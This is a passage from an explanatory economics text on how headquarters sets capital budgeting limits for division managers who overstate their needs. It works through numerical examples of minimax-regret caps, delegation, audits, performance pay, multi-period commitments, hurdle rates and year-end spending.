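A manager might have a project that brings in nothing but gives her a dollar of benefit for every dollar spent. Without payments, she might spend the full 50,000 that the lower cap allowed. With payments, she invests nothing and collects 20,400, so headquarters loses less than half as much. A manager whose project doubles the firm's money gives up the payment and invests up to the new cap, which is nearly 15,000 higher.

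The remaining regret comes from projects that headquarters can't tell apart. At an investment of 33,333, the manager gives up about 33 cents of payment for each further dollar she invests. Suppose one project brings in 1.33 per dollar and its manager has no private benefit, while another brings in 0.33 per dollar and its manager has a private benefit of 1 per dollar. Both managers gain 33 cents on each dollar, so both stop at 33,333. With the productive project, headquarters misses a profit of about 22,200 on the 66,667 left uninvested. With the unproductive one, it loses about 22,200 on the 33,333 invested. In both cases it also pays the manager 13,000, which brings the regret to about 35,200. A schedule that fell more steeply would discourage the productive project as well as the unproductive one.

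Payments help most when the possible upside is large. When α is 10 and B is 1, they cut the worst regret from 90,909 to about 49,500, although the formula raises the cap only from 90,909 to about 95,100. With B still at 1 but α at 0.2, they cut the worst regret only from 16,667 to 16,000.

Payments become useless once B reaches 1 + α or 2, whichever is smaller. Suppose 1 + α and B are both 1.5. A manager with the best possible project gains 50 cents on each dollar spent, all of it profit. A manager whose project brings in nothing gets a benefit of $1.50 from each dollar spent but counts the dollar the firm loses against it, so she also gains 50 cents. The two respond to any payment schedule in the same way, and a payment that both collect only adds to headquarters' loss.

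If B is 2 and a manager's project again brings in nothing, each dollar she invests gives her 2 minus 1, so she is better off by 1. To stop her, headquarters has to pay her a dollar for each dollar she doesn't invest, which is all it saves. With B above 2, it would pay more than it saves. In both cases, the plain cap is the best headquarters can do.

### How much should the worst case count?

Under minimax regret, headquarters sets the cap by the most extreme projects it thinks possible, however unlikely they are. Suppose α is 10 and β is 1, and every project either earns ten dollars on each dollar or loses everything. The cap of 90,909 produces a regret of 90,909 in both cases, and therefore on average. If only one project in a hundred earns the tenfold return, never investing would produce an average regret of just 10,000 (1,000,000 one time in a hundred).

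With only these two projects, a higher cap reduces average regret when the excellent one occurs more than β / (α + β) of the time, which here is one time in eleven. Headquarters may be unable to estimate this probability closely but still be sure that it is far below one in eleven, in which case it knows enough to do better than the minimax cap. The case for the minimax cap is strongest when headquarters can't tell whether the probability is above or below one in eleven.

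Headquarters also has to choose the bounds. Suppose β is 1 and headquarters believes α is 1 when it is really 3. It sets the cap at 50,000 and may miss a profit of 150,000. With the right bound, it would have set the cap at 75,000 and limited its worst regret to 75,000. The opposite mistake costs less. If headquarters believes α is 3 when it is really 1, its worst regret is 75,000 instead of 50,000. Manski accepts that any list of possibilities is subjective, but he wants plausible theory and the available data to support it. Managers have a reason to exaggerate here too, so headquarters would do better to look at the best results of similar firms.

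Another objection is that options headquarters doesn't choose can affect the cap it sets. With α and β both at 1 and a budget of 100,000 dollars, headquarters sets the cap at 50,000, although it could have chosen 100,000. If the budget grows to 200,000, it sets the cap at 100,000, even though nothing has changed about the first 100,000 dollars of investment. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician Herman Chernoff criticised minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. He thought that adding an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski replied in 2011 that meeting the condition is no virtue in itself.

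In this example, the reply is fairly convincing. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the economist Jörg Stoye's eight conditions that together imply minimax regret. One of them, a weaker form of independence, requires that a new option not change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good as the new one. This doesn't apply to the larger budget, because investing all of it would be the best choice if the project were excellent. Headquarters can now miss a larger profit than before, so it has a reason to raise the cap.

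*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision criteria, treats the failure of independence as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. It finds more support for the Hurwicz criterion, a weighted average of an option's best and worst possible results. But this criterion would not give headquarters a moderate limit. A cap of k leads to a profit of αk at best and a loss of βk at worst, so the weighted average is proportional to k. Headquarters would allow the whole budget if the average were positive and nothing if it were negative.

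### The cap as a form of delegation

Economists have studied limits like this since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström set out what they now call the delegation problem. A principal, here headquarters, commits to a set of permitted decisions. An agent who knows more but has different preferences then picks one of them, and neither pays the other. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best set is a single unbroken range, and shows that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. A spending cap is such a range, from zero to k.

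Most of this work assumes the principal can assign probabilities. In Holmström's example, the right decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent always wants a decision higher than that by a fixed amount b, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the decision it wants. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains that the cap should equal the decision the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent wanted to go at least that high. If b is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, because the agent reaches it whenever the right decision is 0.6 or more, and the right decision then averages 0.8. For any b below one half, the cap in this example is 1 − b, so a more biased agent gets less freedom.

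If the principal in this example has no probabilities and uses minimax regret, a partial cap no longer improves the worst case, because any fixed rule that leaves the agent a useful choice will let him overshoot by the full b in some circumstances. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best fixed rule gives the agent complete freedom when b is at most one half and none otherwise.

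The principal can reduce her worst average squared error by choosing the rule at random. When b is one half, complete freedom and a fixed decision both have a worst squared error of 0.25. If she instead fixes the decision at 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything between 0.5 and 1, the worst average squared error falls to 0.1875. The best possible lottery reduces it to about 0.166. Under that lottery, the agent may always take a default of about 0.41 but may never choose anything between about 0.41 and about 0.59. The draw determines whether he may go higher, and how far.

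Choosing the cap by lottery would not lower the worst average regret in the model by Hu and colleagues. Their worst losses, α(K − k) and βk, change linearly with the cap, so drawing a cap of 40,000 or 60,000 with even odds has the same worst average regret as a fixed cap of 50,000. With squared losses, a large mistake counts for more than two mistakes half its size, so the principal has a reason to spread the risk. A fixed cap therefore suits a headquarters for which the second wasted million does about as much harm as the first. The argument for it is weaker if overspending could threaten the whole firm.

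These models also assume that the manager knows how good her project is. If finding out takes effort, a tight limit gives her less reason to try, because she can do little with what she learns. Ball and Gao find that when the agent's bias is small, the principal should keep a cap and also forbid decisions close to the one the agent would make if she learned nothing. Headquarters could do this by ruling out the usual medium-sized budget. The manager would then have to choose between a small project and a large one, so it would be worth learning which was right.

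## Adding audits and performance pay so that the limit can be looser

A fixed limit excludes good projects because headquarters never finds out which requests are overstated. It could find out by auditing a request before funding it, or it could wait for the results and base the manager's pay on them. Audits would fit into existing procedures, since Hoang and colleagues found that nearly all firms require central approval for major investments.

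### How often to check

Suppose headquarters can now audit requests for the project worth 110, which costs 80 or 100 with even odds. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from a published model.) Headquarters grants a request for 80 without an audit. It audits a request for 100 with probability a. The audit costs m and reveals the project's true cost. If that is 100, the manager gets her 100, but if it is 80, she gets no project and also loses something worth 20 to her, such as a bonus or a promotion.

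If her cost is 80 and she asks for 100, she gains 20 in slack when she escapes the audit and loses 20 when she doesn't. She therefore has no reason to lie as long as

20(1 − a) ≤ 20a

which means that headquarters has to audit at least half of the requests for 100. In general, if a false request would yield slack of S and getting caught costs the manager D, the probability that just deters her is S / (S + D). With a penalty of 60, headquarters needs to audit only one request in four. With no penalty it has to audit all of them, because a manager with nothing to lose will always try.

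Auditing half of the requests costs m/2 per request, and each expensive project brings in 10 before that cost, so auditing is better than refusing expensive projects as long as an audit costs less than 20. If an audit costs 8, headquarters gains 30 on a cheap project and 6 on an expensive one, an average of 18. The average would be 15 if headquarters refused expensive projects and 20 if it had full information. If an audit costs more than 20, headquarters should go back to paying no more than 80.

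The comparison changes when cheap projects are rare. Suppose only one project in four costs 80. Without audits, headquarters would do best to fund every request at 100, for a gain of 10. Auditing half of the requests is better only if an audit costs less than about 13.3.

When the threat of an audit works, managers don't lie, so every audit confirms the request. Once a request has arrived, headquarters could therefore save money by skipping the audit. But if managers expect it to skip audits, they will overstate their costs again. Headquarters therefore has to commit to auditing, just as it had to commit to the limit. An internal audit department with its own budget and a fixed quota of requests to check might make that easier.

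Audits also help when costs are spread evenly between 80 and 120, where the best cut-off was 95. Suppose an audit costs 5 and headquarters audits every request above a certain size, so it needs no penalty. A project that costs 100 then costs headquarters 105 in total. Headquarters should fund audited projects that cost up to 105, at which point the total reaches 110.

It still has to decide how much to pay without an audit. Raising that amount by a tiny sum d saves an audit on a share f(c)d of the projects but adds d to the budget of every cheaper one, a share F(c). The two effects balance when

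F(c) / f(c) = m

In the example the left-hand side is c − 80, so headquarters should pay 85 without an audit. It audits requests between 85 and 105, pays the true cost, and rejects anything higher. Its average gain rises from 5.63 to 8.13, and forgone surplus falls from 2.81 to 0.31. The highest cost it will fund rises from 95 to 105, but the budget a division can get without an audit falls from 95 to 85. As audits become more expensive, these two limits move closer together. They meet at 95 when an audit costs 15, and audits are then no longer worthwhile.

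### When the manager wants capital itself

Harris and Raviv's *The Capital Budgeting Process* (1996) presents the best-known model of audits in capital budgeting. The manager in the model likes having capital to invest, so she exaggerates how productive it would be in her division. Headquarters can learn the truth through a costly audit. According to Malenko's summary in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (2018), the best procedure gives the manager an initial spending limit, which she can raise only by risking an audit. Harris and Raviv find that divisions invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't.

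An example, again with invented numbers, shows where both distortions come from. An investment of k brings in 20√k in present value if the division's productivity is low and 40√k if it is high. The two cases are equally likely. The best investment is 100 in the low case, for a profit of 100, and 400 in the high case, for a profit of 400. The manager wants as much capital as she can get, and headquarters can't reward her with anything else.

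Without audits, every manager would claim high productivity, so headquarters would have to give them all the same amount. The best single amount is 225, which is too much for the low-productivity division and too little for the high-productivity one. The profit in each case is 25 below what it could be.

With audits, headquarters can let a manager spend up to an initial limit and consider requests for more. If it audits a request and finds it honest, it grants the full 400. If it finds the request false, the division gets nothing. If it doesn't audit, it grants some amount that it has announced in advance. A manager with low productivity will stay within the initial limit as long as

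initial limit ≥ (1 − a) × grant without audit

where a is again the probability of an audit. The initial limit matters here because it is what she stands to lose.

Headquarters could keep both investments at their best levels by setting the initial limit at 100, auditing three in four requests for more, and granting 400 to any request it doesn't audit. A false request would then get 400 one time in four, which is worth no more than the certain 100. But if each audit costs 50, that policy costs 37.50 per request. Headquarters can audit less often if it makes false requests less tempting, either by raising the initial limit or by lowering the grant without audit. Small changes to either cost almost nothing, because the last unit invested at 100 or at 400 only just breaks even. Headquarters therefore does best by doing some of both, so the low-productivity division gets more than 100 and the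 high-productivity division sometimes gets less than 400.

| Cost of an audit | Initial limit | Chance of an audit | Grant without audit | Headquarters' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% | 400 | 250 |
| 20 | 111 | 69% | 361 | 243 |
| 50 | 136 | 56% | 306 | 233 |
| 75 | 169 | 36% | 264 | 228 |
| 100 or more | 225 | 0% | 225 | 225 |

As audits become more expensive, headquarters lets divisions spend more without asking and gives them less when they ask. Once an audit costs 100, headquarters stops auditing and refuses all spending above 225. A low-productivity division invests any capital it gets beyond 100, and that extra investment earns back only part of its cost.

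The overspending occurs because capital is the only reward headquarters can offer. Malenko's one-project version of the model also allows cash. It rules out random audits, so headquarters must either always or never audit requests of a given size. Every report that headquarters doesn't audit must leave the manager equally well off, since she would otherwise choose the one that benefits her most.

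Suppose, in the example, that she gets a private benefit of 0.2 from each unit of capital and that the limit is fixed at 225. If she spends all of it, her benefit is 45. Headquarters can ask a low-productivity division to spend less and make up the lost benefit in cash, much like the payment for restraint in Hu and colleagues' model. Each unit cut requires 0.2 in cash, so headquarters stops cutting at 156, where the last unit invested loses 0.2, rather than going all the way down to 100. Cash therefore reduces the overspending from 125 to 56.

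For the largest requests, headquarters audits when holding the division to the limit would lose more than the audit costs. A limit of 225 loses 25 if the division earns 40√k, so an audit is worthwhile if it costs less than 25. If the division earns 60√k, the loss is 225. A fixed limit loses more on larger projects, so in Malenko's model headquarters audits every request above a threshold and none below. Divisions just below the threshold lose the most, because their projects merit more capital than the limit allows but not enough more to justify an audit.

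### One limit for several projects

A manager often has more than one project, and Harris and Raviv extended their model to cover this case in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998). According to Malenko, the same procedure applies with two projects, except that the manager receives a single initial limit for both and decides how to divide it. Headquarters avoids the cost of investigating each project. Harris and Raviv find that headquarters delegates more when investigations cost more, as in the table above.

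Suppose a manager has two projects like the one in the table, each with an even chance of high productivity, and audits are too expensive to use. Headquarters could give her 225 for each project, or give her 450 and let her divide it. Since she will spend 450 either way, her taste for capital doesn't affect how she divides it, and even a slight concern for profit will lead her to divide it well. If one project is highly productive and the other isn't, she puts 360 into the better one and 90 into the other, and the total profit is 499 instead of 450. The average profit is 474 with the shared limit, compared with 450 with two separate limits and 500 under full information.

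The shared limit doesn't help when both projects turn out equally good or equally bad. It can also backfire if the manager prefers one project for reasons of her own. Harris and Raviv assume that her preferences are similar but not identical to those of headquarters, which would not be true of a manager who spends all 450 on a favourite project.

### Tying pay to results

*Capital Budgeting and Compensation with Asymmetric Information and Moral Hazard* (Bernardo, Cai and Luo, 2001) leaves out audits and lets headquarters design the manager's pay instead. The manager tends to overstate the quality of her project and to avoid effort that would make it more valuable. In the best arrangement, a manager who reports a better project gets more performance pay and a smaller fixed wage.

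To see why this deters overstatement, suppose, again with invented figures, that a good project succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 40 per cent. Headquarters would like to give a good project 100 more units of capital than a weak one, and each unit is worth 0.1 to the manager. She will leave unless she expects to earn at least 20.

If headquarters pays every manager a salary of 20, a manager with a weak project gains by calling it good, because she enjoys the extra capital without losing any pay. Headquarters can instead offer anyone who reports a good project no salary and a bonus of 25 if the project succeeds. A manager with a good project expects 80 per cent of 25, or 20, so the bonus costs headquarters no more on average than the salary. A manager with a weak project who calls it good expects only 10 in pay. The extra capital is worth another 10 to her, so she does no better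 than by telling the truth and taking the salary.

The bonus costs the same as a salary when the manager is honest, but it is worth only half as much to a dishonest manager. The limit alone couldn't distinguish between them, because a unit of slack was worth the same to every manager who got it.

But the bonus can deter only a limited amount of exaggeration. Suppose a good project could use 140 extra units. The manager's enjoyment from a false report rises to 14, which, added to the expected bonus of 10, makes 24. Headquarters can't lower the bonus, because honest managers would leave, and it can't fine the manager for failure, because she has no money. So it has to raise the salary for weak projects to 24. Each unit of capital beyond 100 therefore costs headquarters an extra 0.1 for every manager who has a weak project. If weak and good projects are equally common, headquarters should stop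 expanding the good one when the last unit earns 0.1 more than it costs. If there are three weak projects for every good one, it should stop when the last unit earns 0.3 more than it costs.

Under the net-present-value rule, the firm would keep investing until the last unit added no net value. In this example, the shortfall from that level appears only beyond 100 extra units. In the model by Bernardo, Cai and Luo, where pay also has to motivate effort, the firm always invests less than it would under what they call a naive application of the rule, which ignores the incentive problem. Performance pay therefore reduces the need for rationing but does not remove it.

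Their result also affects how to interpret data on pay. In this model, managers get more performance pay because they already have better projects. If firms with more performance pay turn out to be more valuable, the pay may therefore not be the cause.

The manager in these examples knows from the start whether her project is good. Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, considers one who has to work to find out. Suppose half of all projects are good and finding out takes effort that she counts as a loss of 1. Under the contract Laux derives, she gets 4 if she proposes a project and it succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 2 if she reports that it should not go ahead. Investigating brings her 3 on average, or 2 after subtracting her effort. She would also average 2 by proposing every project without investigating or by turning every project down, so she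 has no reason to avoid the work. Without the payment for not proposing a project, she would always propose one.

That contract leaves her 2 better off than she needs to be. Laux shows that headquarters can reduce this surplus by making applications laborious, with long presentations and detailed financial analyses. If an application takes effort worth 2 to her, headquarters can drop the payment for turning a project down and still pay 4 for success. She is then willing to apply only when she knows the project is good, and her average pay falls from 3 to 2. The paperwork works even if it has no other use, because a manager with a poor project has less to gain from doing it.

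### Two divisions

When divisions share a headquarters, a good project in one can increase investment in another. *Capital Budgeting in Multi-Division Firms* (Bernardo, Cai and Luo, 2002) shows this in a model with two divisions, where each manager can supply information and effort that help either project. Headquarters underinvests in both projects, but by less in one when the other is better. The effect is stronger when managers are harder to motivate and when the returns on the two projects move together. The model predicts that a division inside a firm will invest more than it would on its own when the other divisions do well, and less when they do badly.

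A likely reason is that profit-sharing rises with the quality of both projects. A manager who earns a large share of profits because the other project is good has more to lose from wasting capital on her own project. In the published version, *Capital Budgeting in Multidivision Firms* (2004), the pay contracts follow the same pattern as with one division. The firm again generally underinvests, and managers also put in less effort than is ideal.

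Headquarters can be more generous to a division when another division has a good project, but it can be stricter with a division that everyone knows tends to have better opportunities. In *A theory of socialistic internal capital markets*, Bernardo, Luo and Wang find that this stronger division gets weaker incentives, and its manager works less. Headquarters responds by favouring the weaker division when it selects projects, especially when the gap in average quality is wide.

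### What headquarters has to observe

An audit requires headquarters to find out what a project needs, or how productive it would be, before spending the money. With performance pay, headquarters does not need to know this in advance, but it must later be able to see how the project turned out and how much of the outcome the project caused.

A bonus costs the firm more when results arrive late. In the example above, suppose success becomes visible only after five years, and the manager discounts the future at 20 per cent a year while the firm's cost of capital is 8 per cent. To be worth 25 to her today, the bonus must be about 62 when it is paid, which costs the firm about 42 in present value. Since honest managers collect it 80 per cent of the time, the expected cost is 34, compared with 20 for immediate results. If a manager knows she will have left by then and forfeited the bonus, it doesn't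 restrain her.

It is also hard to reward a manager for results that depend on other people or that appear in someone else's accounts. Malenko gives the example of an advertising campaign, whose value to the firm may be quite different from the extra sales of the advertised product. Spending on social responsibility poses a similar problem because its goals are not monetary.

Suppose other factors affect the measured outcome so much that a good project appears to succeed 65 per cent of the time and a weak one 55 per cent. The bonus then has to be about 31 to give an honest manager with a good project 20 on average. A manager who falsely reports a good project expects about 17 from the bonus, and the extra capital brings her total to 27. Headquarters would have to pay her 27 to get her to admit that the project is weak. If the two percentages were equal, the bonus would be no better than a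 salary at discouraging false reports.

An audit doesn't have these problems, but a manager can mislead the auditor. She usually chooses which documents he sees, and she may understand the technology much better than he does. In the two-cost example, headquarters had to audit half of the requests when audits were perfect. If audits detect only 80 per cent of false requests, it has to audit 62.5 per cent of them, and auditing is better than refusing only if an audit costs less than 16. If audits detect half of false requests, headquarters has to audit every request. If they detect fewer than half, even auditing every request isn't enough, and headquarters must either raise the penalty or refuse some requests that have passed the audit.

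Raising the penalty is risky if auditors also sometimes accuse honest managers of overstating. A manager whose project really costs 100 gets no slack from it, so if there is any chance of a false accusation, a large penalty may persuade her not to apply. Headquarters then loses good projects again, this time because honest managers don't propose them.

Audits could be more careful for larger sums. In an extension of Malenko's model with several kinds of audit, headquarters uses the better but more expensive kinds on larger projects. But in Baiman and colleagues' example, the auditor would not have learned how many people the market test needed by being more careful.

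Audits have an advantage over performance pay when managers are sincerely too optimistic. A manager who believes that her weak project has an 80 per cent chance of success will accept the bonus of 25, and headquarters will give her the extra capital. An auditor who looks at the project itself might notice the error.

Audits and performance pay could both fail for a ten-year research programme. Its results come too late for a bonus to work well, and the researchers asking for the money may be the people best able to judge how much the programme needs. Headquarters can set a plain limit without observing the results or the true need, so it may have to keep the limit strict for projects like these.

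## Holding the limit across periods and project stages

In the two-cost example, headquarters is tempted to offer 100 to a division that has turned down 80. The one-period model rules this out because it ends with the division's answer, but in a real firm the division can ask again next year.

### What a second offer costs

Suppose headquarters always gives in after a year, and the delay reduces the value of any gain by a tenth for both sides. A manager with a cost of 80 can wait for the 100 and keep 20, which is worth 18 to her now. She will accept a first offer only if it leaves her at least 18, so headquarters has to start at 98. Headquarters then gains 12 on a cheap project and 9 on an expensive one (a gain of 10, received a year late), for an average of 10.5. It would average 15 with a firm limit and 10 if it funded every request immediately.

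If headquarters gives in with probability s, and managers know this, the first offer has to be 80 + 18s. The average gain is then

½(30 − 18s) + ½(9s) = 15 − 4.5s

so even occasional exceptions are expensive, because they raise the price of every cheap project. A headquarters that expects many similar requests therefore has some reason to stand firm without any formal commitment. One exception brings in 10 at most. If it convinced every division that headquarters always gives in, the loss on the next three projects would be 13.5. But this works only if the divisions hear about each other's refusals, and it fails for a one-off project.

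A fixed budget can make it harder for headquarters to give in. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* distinguishes this form of *capital rationing* from a high hurdle rate because the firm must raise more capital, at a cost, before it can invest further. A firm with a high hurdle rate and cash in the bank can approve the project without raising anything. In the two-cost example, headquarters gains 10 by giving in, so it will refuse if raising the extra money costs more than 10.

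That protection is weaker for valuable projects. If the project were worth 180, headquarters would gain 80 by giving in and would pay 10 to raise the money. The budget also gives little protection in a firm that can move spare cash between divisions at no cost. Such a firm would have to put the cash out of its own reach, for instance by paying it to shareholders.

### Rewarding an honest report later

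*Resource Rationing And Organizational Slack In A 2-Period Model* (Antle and Fellingham, 1990) extends the one-period model to a manager who finds a new, unrelated project in each period. Headquarters can now offer her terms on the second project that depend on what she reports about the first.

In an invented example, each project is worth 110 and has a 40 per cent chance of costing 80 and a 60 per cent chance of costing 100. Headquarters gains 12 per period on average if it sets a limit of 80, and 10 if it funds every project at 100. If it treats the two periods separately, it can therefore make at most 24 on average.

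Headquarters can do better by linking the periods. If the manager reports 80 in the first period, headquarters pays 80 and promises to pay 100 for her next project, whatever its actual cost. The promise is worth 8 to her, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the project will cost 80 and she will keep the other 20. It costs headquarters only 2, because it also lets the project go ahead if it costs 100. If she reports 100 in the first period, headquarters funds that project with a probability of 40 per cent and pays no more than 80 in the second period.

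A manager with a cheap first project now expects 8 if she tells the truth and the same if she lies (40 per cent of 20). Headquarters gains 40 over the two periods after a low report and 16 on average after a high one, for an overall average of 25.6. In the one-period model, it couldn't gain by funding expensive projects some of the time, because it had to pay managers money to be honest. Here it rewards honesty with future slack, and it loses less from that slack than the manager gains.

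Headquarters now has to keep a promise to be generous, but when the second period arrives, it would gain 12 by refusing to pay more than 80 and only 10 by keeping the promise. The example also assumes that the two projects are unrelated. If a low cost this year made a low cost next year more likely, an honest manager would reveal information about her next request.

### A spending account

In Malenko's dynamic model, projects of different sizes arrive at random, and the relationship between headquarters and the manager has no fixed end. The manager enjoys each dollar she invests, and only she knows when a project has arrived and how good it is. Under certain conditions, the best policy combines a spending account with a size threshold for individual projects.

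Headquarters gives the manager an opening balance and adds to it over time. She can spend it on any project without asking, and each dollar she spends reduces the balance by a dollar. If she thinks a project deserves more than the threshold, she can pass it to headquarters, which always audits it. If the audit confirms that it does, headquarters pays for the whole project and does not reduce her balance. Otherwise, headquarters cuts her balance to zero.

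The account restrains her because money she spends today is unavailable for later projects. For this to work, she must not gain by spending sooner rather than later. If she discounts the future at 12 per cent a year, an account that grows at 12 per cent makes her indifferent about when to spend, and she is then willing to choose the timing that suits headquarters. But she also enjoys the projects headquarters pays for, so the account has to grow more slowly to allow for them. Malenko's formula for the growth rate comes down to

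g = ρ − A / B

where ρ is her discount rate, B is the balance and A is the amount headquarters expects to spend on audited projects per year. With a balance of 1,000,000 and expected audited spending of 40,000 a year, the account should grow by 8 per cent, or 80,000 a year. At a certain ceiling it stops growing and headquarters pays her cash instead.

Malenko shows that headquarters should sometimes audit a project before the account is empty. A project that needs 600,000 would fit within a balance of 1,000,000, but it would leave only 400,000 for later projects. Once the harm to those projects exceeds the cost of an audit, headquarters should audit the current project and fund it separately. It has no reason to charge the account as well, since the audit has already ruled out exaggeration.

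More expensive audits raise the threshold and make the account grow faster, because headquarters pays for fewer projects itself. Malenko found this in every numerical version he tried but did not prove it. The threshold also changes with the balance. When the balance is low, the manager invests less in each project than under the net-present-value rule, and headquarters spends less even on projects that pass an audit. A high balance can lead to too much investment. If headquarters can observe results, it should add to the account after a success and reduce it after a failure.

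Headquarters still has to refuse to top up an empty account, even when the manager is missing profitable small projects. The audited route for large projects is easier to commit to. In a related model, Halac studies a rule that lets an agent choose anything up to a threshold, or request an audit and get the efficient decision if the threshold constrains her enough. This rule is best when audits are cheap. When they are more expensive, it may be better to audit only medium-sized requests, but that can require headquarters to make a decision it knows is inefficient. If headquarters can't commit to doing so, the threshold rule is always best.

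### Continuing a losing project and stopping a profitable one

A research project often needs a second round of funding, and by then headquarters knows more about its prospects. In Baiman and colleagues' two-stage model, only the manager knows what the research will cost, but once the research is done, everyone sees what the project is worth. The manager enjoys her slack only if the project continues, and headquarters can't recover the money if it stops.

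Headquarters sets one hurdle for the research stage, which excludes some worthwhile projects. At the second stage, the hurdle depends on the research cost the manager reported. It can be so low after a low report that headquarters continues a project that will lose money from then on, or so high after a high report that headquarters stops one that would make money.

An invented example shows why headquarters would commit to this. The research costs 10 or 20 with equal probability. Afterwards, continuing is worth 78, 6 or −2 to headquarters, each with probability one third. Headquarters announces the following rule in advance.

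| Value of continuing | After a report of 10 | After a report of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | Continue | Continue |
| 6 | Continue | Stop |
| −2 | Continue | Stop |

A manager who reports a cost of 20 gets a budget of 20. If her research really costs 10, she has slack of 10 but enjoys it only one time in three, so the lie is worth 3.33 to her on average. A manager who reports 10 is certain to enjoy her slack, so headquarters can get the truth by giving her a budget of 13.33, which leaves her slack of 3.33. Headquarters' average gain is 10.

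Suppose headquarters instead continues at the second stage whenever the value is positive. The research budget then can't depend on the report, so to fund all research, headquarters would have to pay 20 whether the research is cheap or expensive, for an average gain of 8. It would do better to fund only the cheap research and gain 9. With full information it would gain 13. Committing to the rule in the table raises the gain from 9 to 10 and allows the expensive research to go ahead. In the general model, headquarters still rations research money, but less than it would without the commitment.

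Both distortions save more than they cost. Stopping the project worth 6 after a report of 20 loses 2 on average, but it makes lying less attractive and cuts the budget for cheap research from 16.67 to 13.33. Continuing the project worth −2 after a report of 10 loses 0.67 on average. If headquarters stopped it instead, the manager would enjoy her slack only two times in three, so headquarters would have to give her a budget of 15.

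Headquarters continues the losing project to keep a promise, although to an outsider this would look like an escalation error, in which someone keeps investing because of what they have already spent. The argument for continuing depends on slack being lost when a project stops. Baiman and colleagues show that headquarters would never continue a losing project if it could recover the slack. The model therefore suits research that needs specialised equipment with little resale value better than it suits a project whose staff and machines can move to other work.

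### Whether a high hurdle discourages effort

The examples so far assume that project quality is fixed. A manager may be able to improve a project before proposing it, but she has little reason to do so if a strict limit takes away everything she would gain.

Suppose a project worth 110 has a 20 per cent chance of costing 80 and otherwise costs 100. The manager can raise that chance to 60 per cent by doing development work that headquarters can't observe and that she counts as a loss of 2. Under a limit of 80 she has no slack, so she doesn't do the work, and headquarters gains 6 on average. It would gain 10 by always funding the project at 100.

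A limit of 85 is better than either. The manager keeps 5 if the project is cheap, and her work makes that 40 percentage points more likely, so she gains 2 on average, just enough to make up for her effort. Headquarters then gains 25 on 60 per cent of projects, or 15 on average. If it could observe her work, it could pay her 2 for it and return to a limit of 80, for an average gain of 16.

Dutta and Fan (2009), in *Hurdle Rates and Project Development Efforts*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model. When headquarters can't observe development effort, the best hurdle rate is always lower than when it can, and may even be below the cost of capital. Hurdles should be higher in firms whose opportunities are relatively good or relatively poor than in firms whose opportunities are in between.

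Once the manager in the example has done the work, headquarters would gain 18 instead of 15 by lowering the limit from 85 to 80. If she expects that, she won't do the work. So headquarters has to commit to neither tightening the limit after she has done the work nor loosening it after a refusal. Arya and colleagues find that coarse or late information can sometimes help, because if headquarters knew the exact cost early enough to act on it, it would leave the manager nothing for her search.

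Delegation is another way to keep the promise. Dutta and Fan, in *Incentives for Innovation and Delegated versus Centralized Capital Budgeting*, compare a headquarters that investigates each project before deciding with one that leaves the decision to the manager. Under delegation, headquarters bases the manager's pay on the division's profit after a charge for the capital it uses, and sets the rate of that charge in advance. Delegation always leads to more development effort, but headquarters loses the use of anything it might have learned by investigating.

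Dutta and Fan expect firms to delegate more when projects are large, because development work then has more effect. Harris and Raviv's model suggests the opposite, that large projects need central control. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about managers. Harris and Raviv's manager wants capital for its own sake and doesn't respond to pay, while Dutta and Fan's manager responds to pay and has to create the project before anyone can invest in it.

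A high hurdle can have the opposite effect on a manager whose only task is to investigate a project. *Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information* (Chen and Jiang, 2004) studies a manager who shares in the profits and knows no more about them than headquarters does. Suppose a project will earn 40 or lose 20 with even odds, and the manager takes a tenth of any profit or loss. With no hurdle, headquarters approves the project without an investigation, because it earns 10 on average. Investigating would let her avoid the loss, which is worth 1 to her on average.

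If headquarters requires an expected profit of 15, it will reject the project unless someone shows that it is good. The manager now gets nothing without an investigation and 2 on average with one, so the hurdle doubles her incentive to investigate. If investigating costs her 1.5, she does it only when there is a hurdle. The average profit, before her share, then rises from 10 to 20. The disadvantage is that headquarters also has to reject projects when the investigation is inconclusive. If one in five is, headquarters rejects projects that would earn 10 on average, and the average profit is 16 instead of 20.

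A high hurdle that encourages managers to check existing proposals may discourage them from developing new ones, so its effect depends on which kind of work the firm needs.

### Getting round the limit

Divisions can also comply with a limit but defeat its purpose by splitting projects. If projects above 100,000 need central approval, a manager can present one project of 240,000 as three of 80,000. This matters because divisions make much of their spending without central approval, an estimated 40 per cent of capital expenditures in a survey of 115 firms that Malenko cites. Headquarters can look for clusters of projects just below the threshold, or for several related purchases within a few weeks.

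Malenko's rule gives managers less reason to split projects, because small projects use up the manager's account and audited ones don't. If a large project would pass an audit, the manager does better to submit it whole. If it would fail, she can still split it, but she has to pay for every part from her account. The rule may also tempt managers to combine small projects into a large one so that headquarters pays. The auditor would then need to check whether the parts belong together.

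Annual budgets cause a different problem, because managers usually lose unspent money at the end of the year. In *On a Spending Spree*, Décaire and Sosyura matched about $608.5 billion of advertising spending by 539 firms from 2010 to 2019 to store sales. Average spending rose by 44 per cent in the last month of the financial year. Managers who had spent less than in the previous year accounted for the rise, using up 88 per cent of what they had left. Those who didn't spend their surplus tended to receive less the following year.

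The late advertisements brought in less revenue, cost more per viewer, and were more likely to lose money than other advertisements by the same managers. Seasonal demand doesn't explain this. When a firm moved the end of its financial year from June to December, for example, the weak results moved too. Managers also didn't always do badly when they were in a hurry. The best television slots go on sale between mid-May and the end of June, and managers whose budgets expired in that period got results at least as good as usual.

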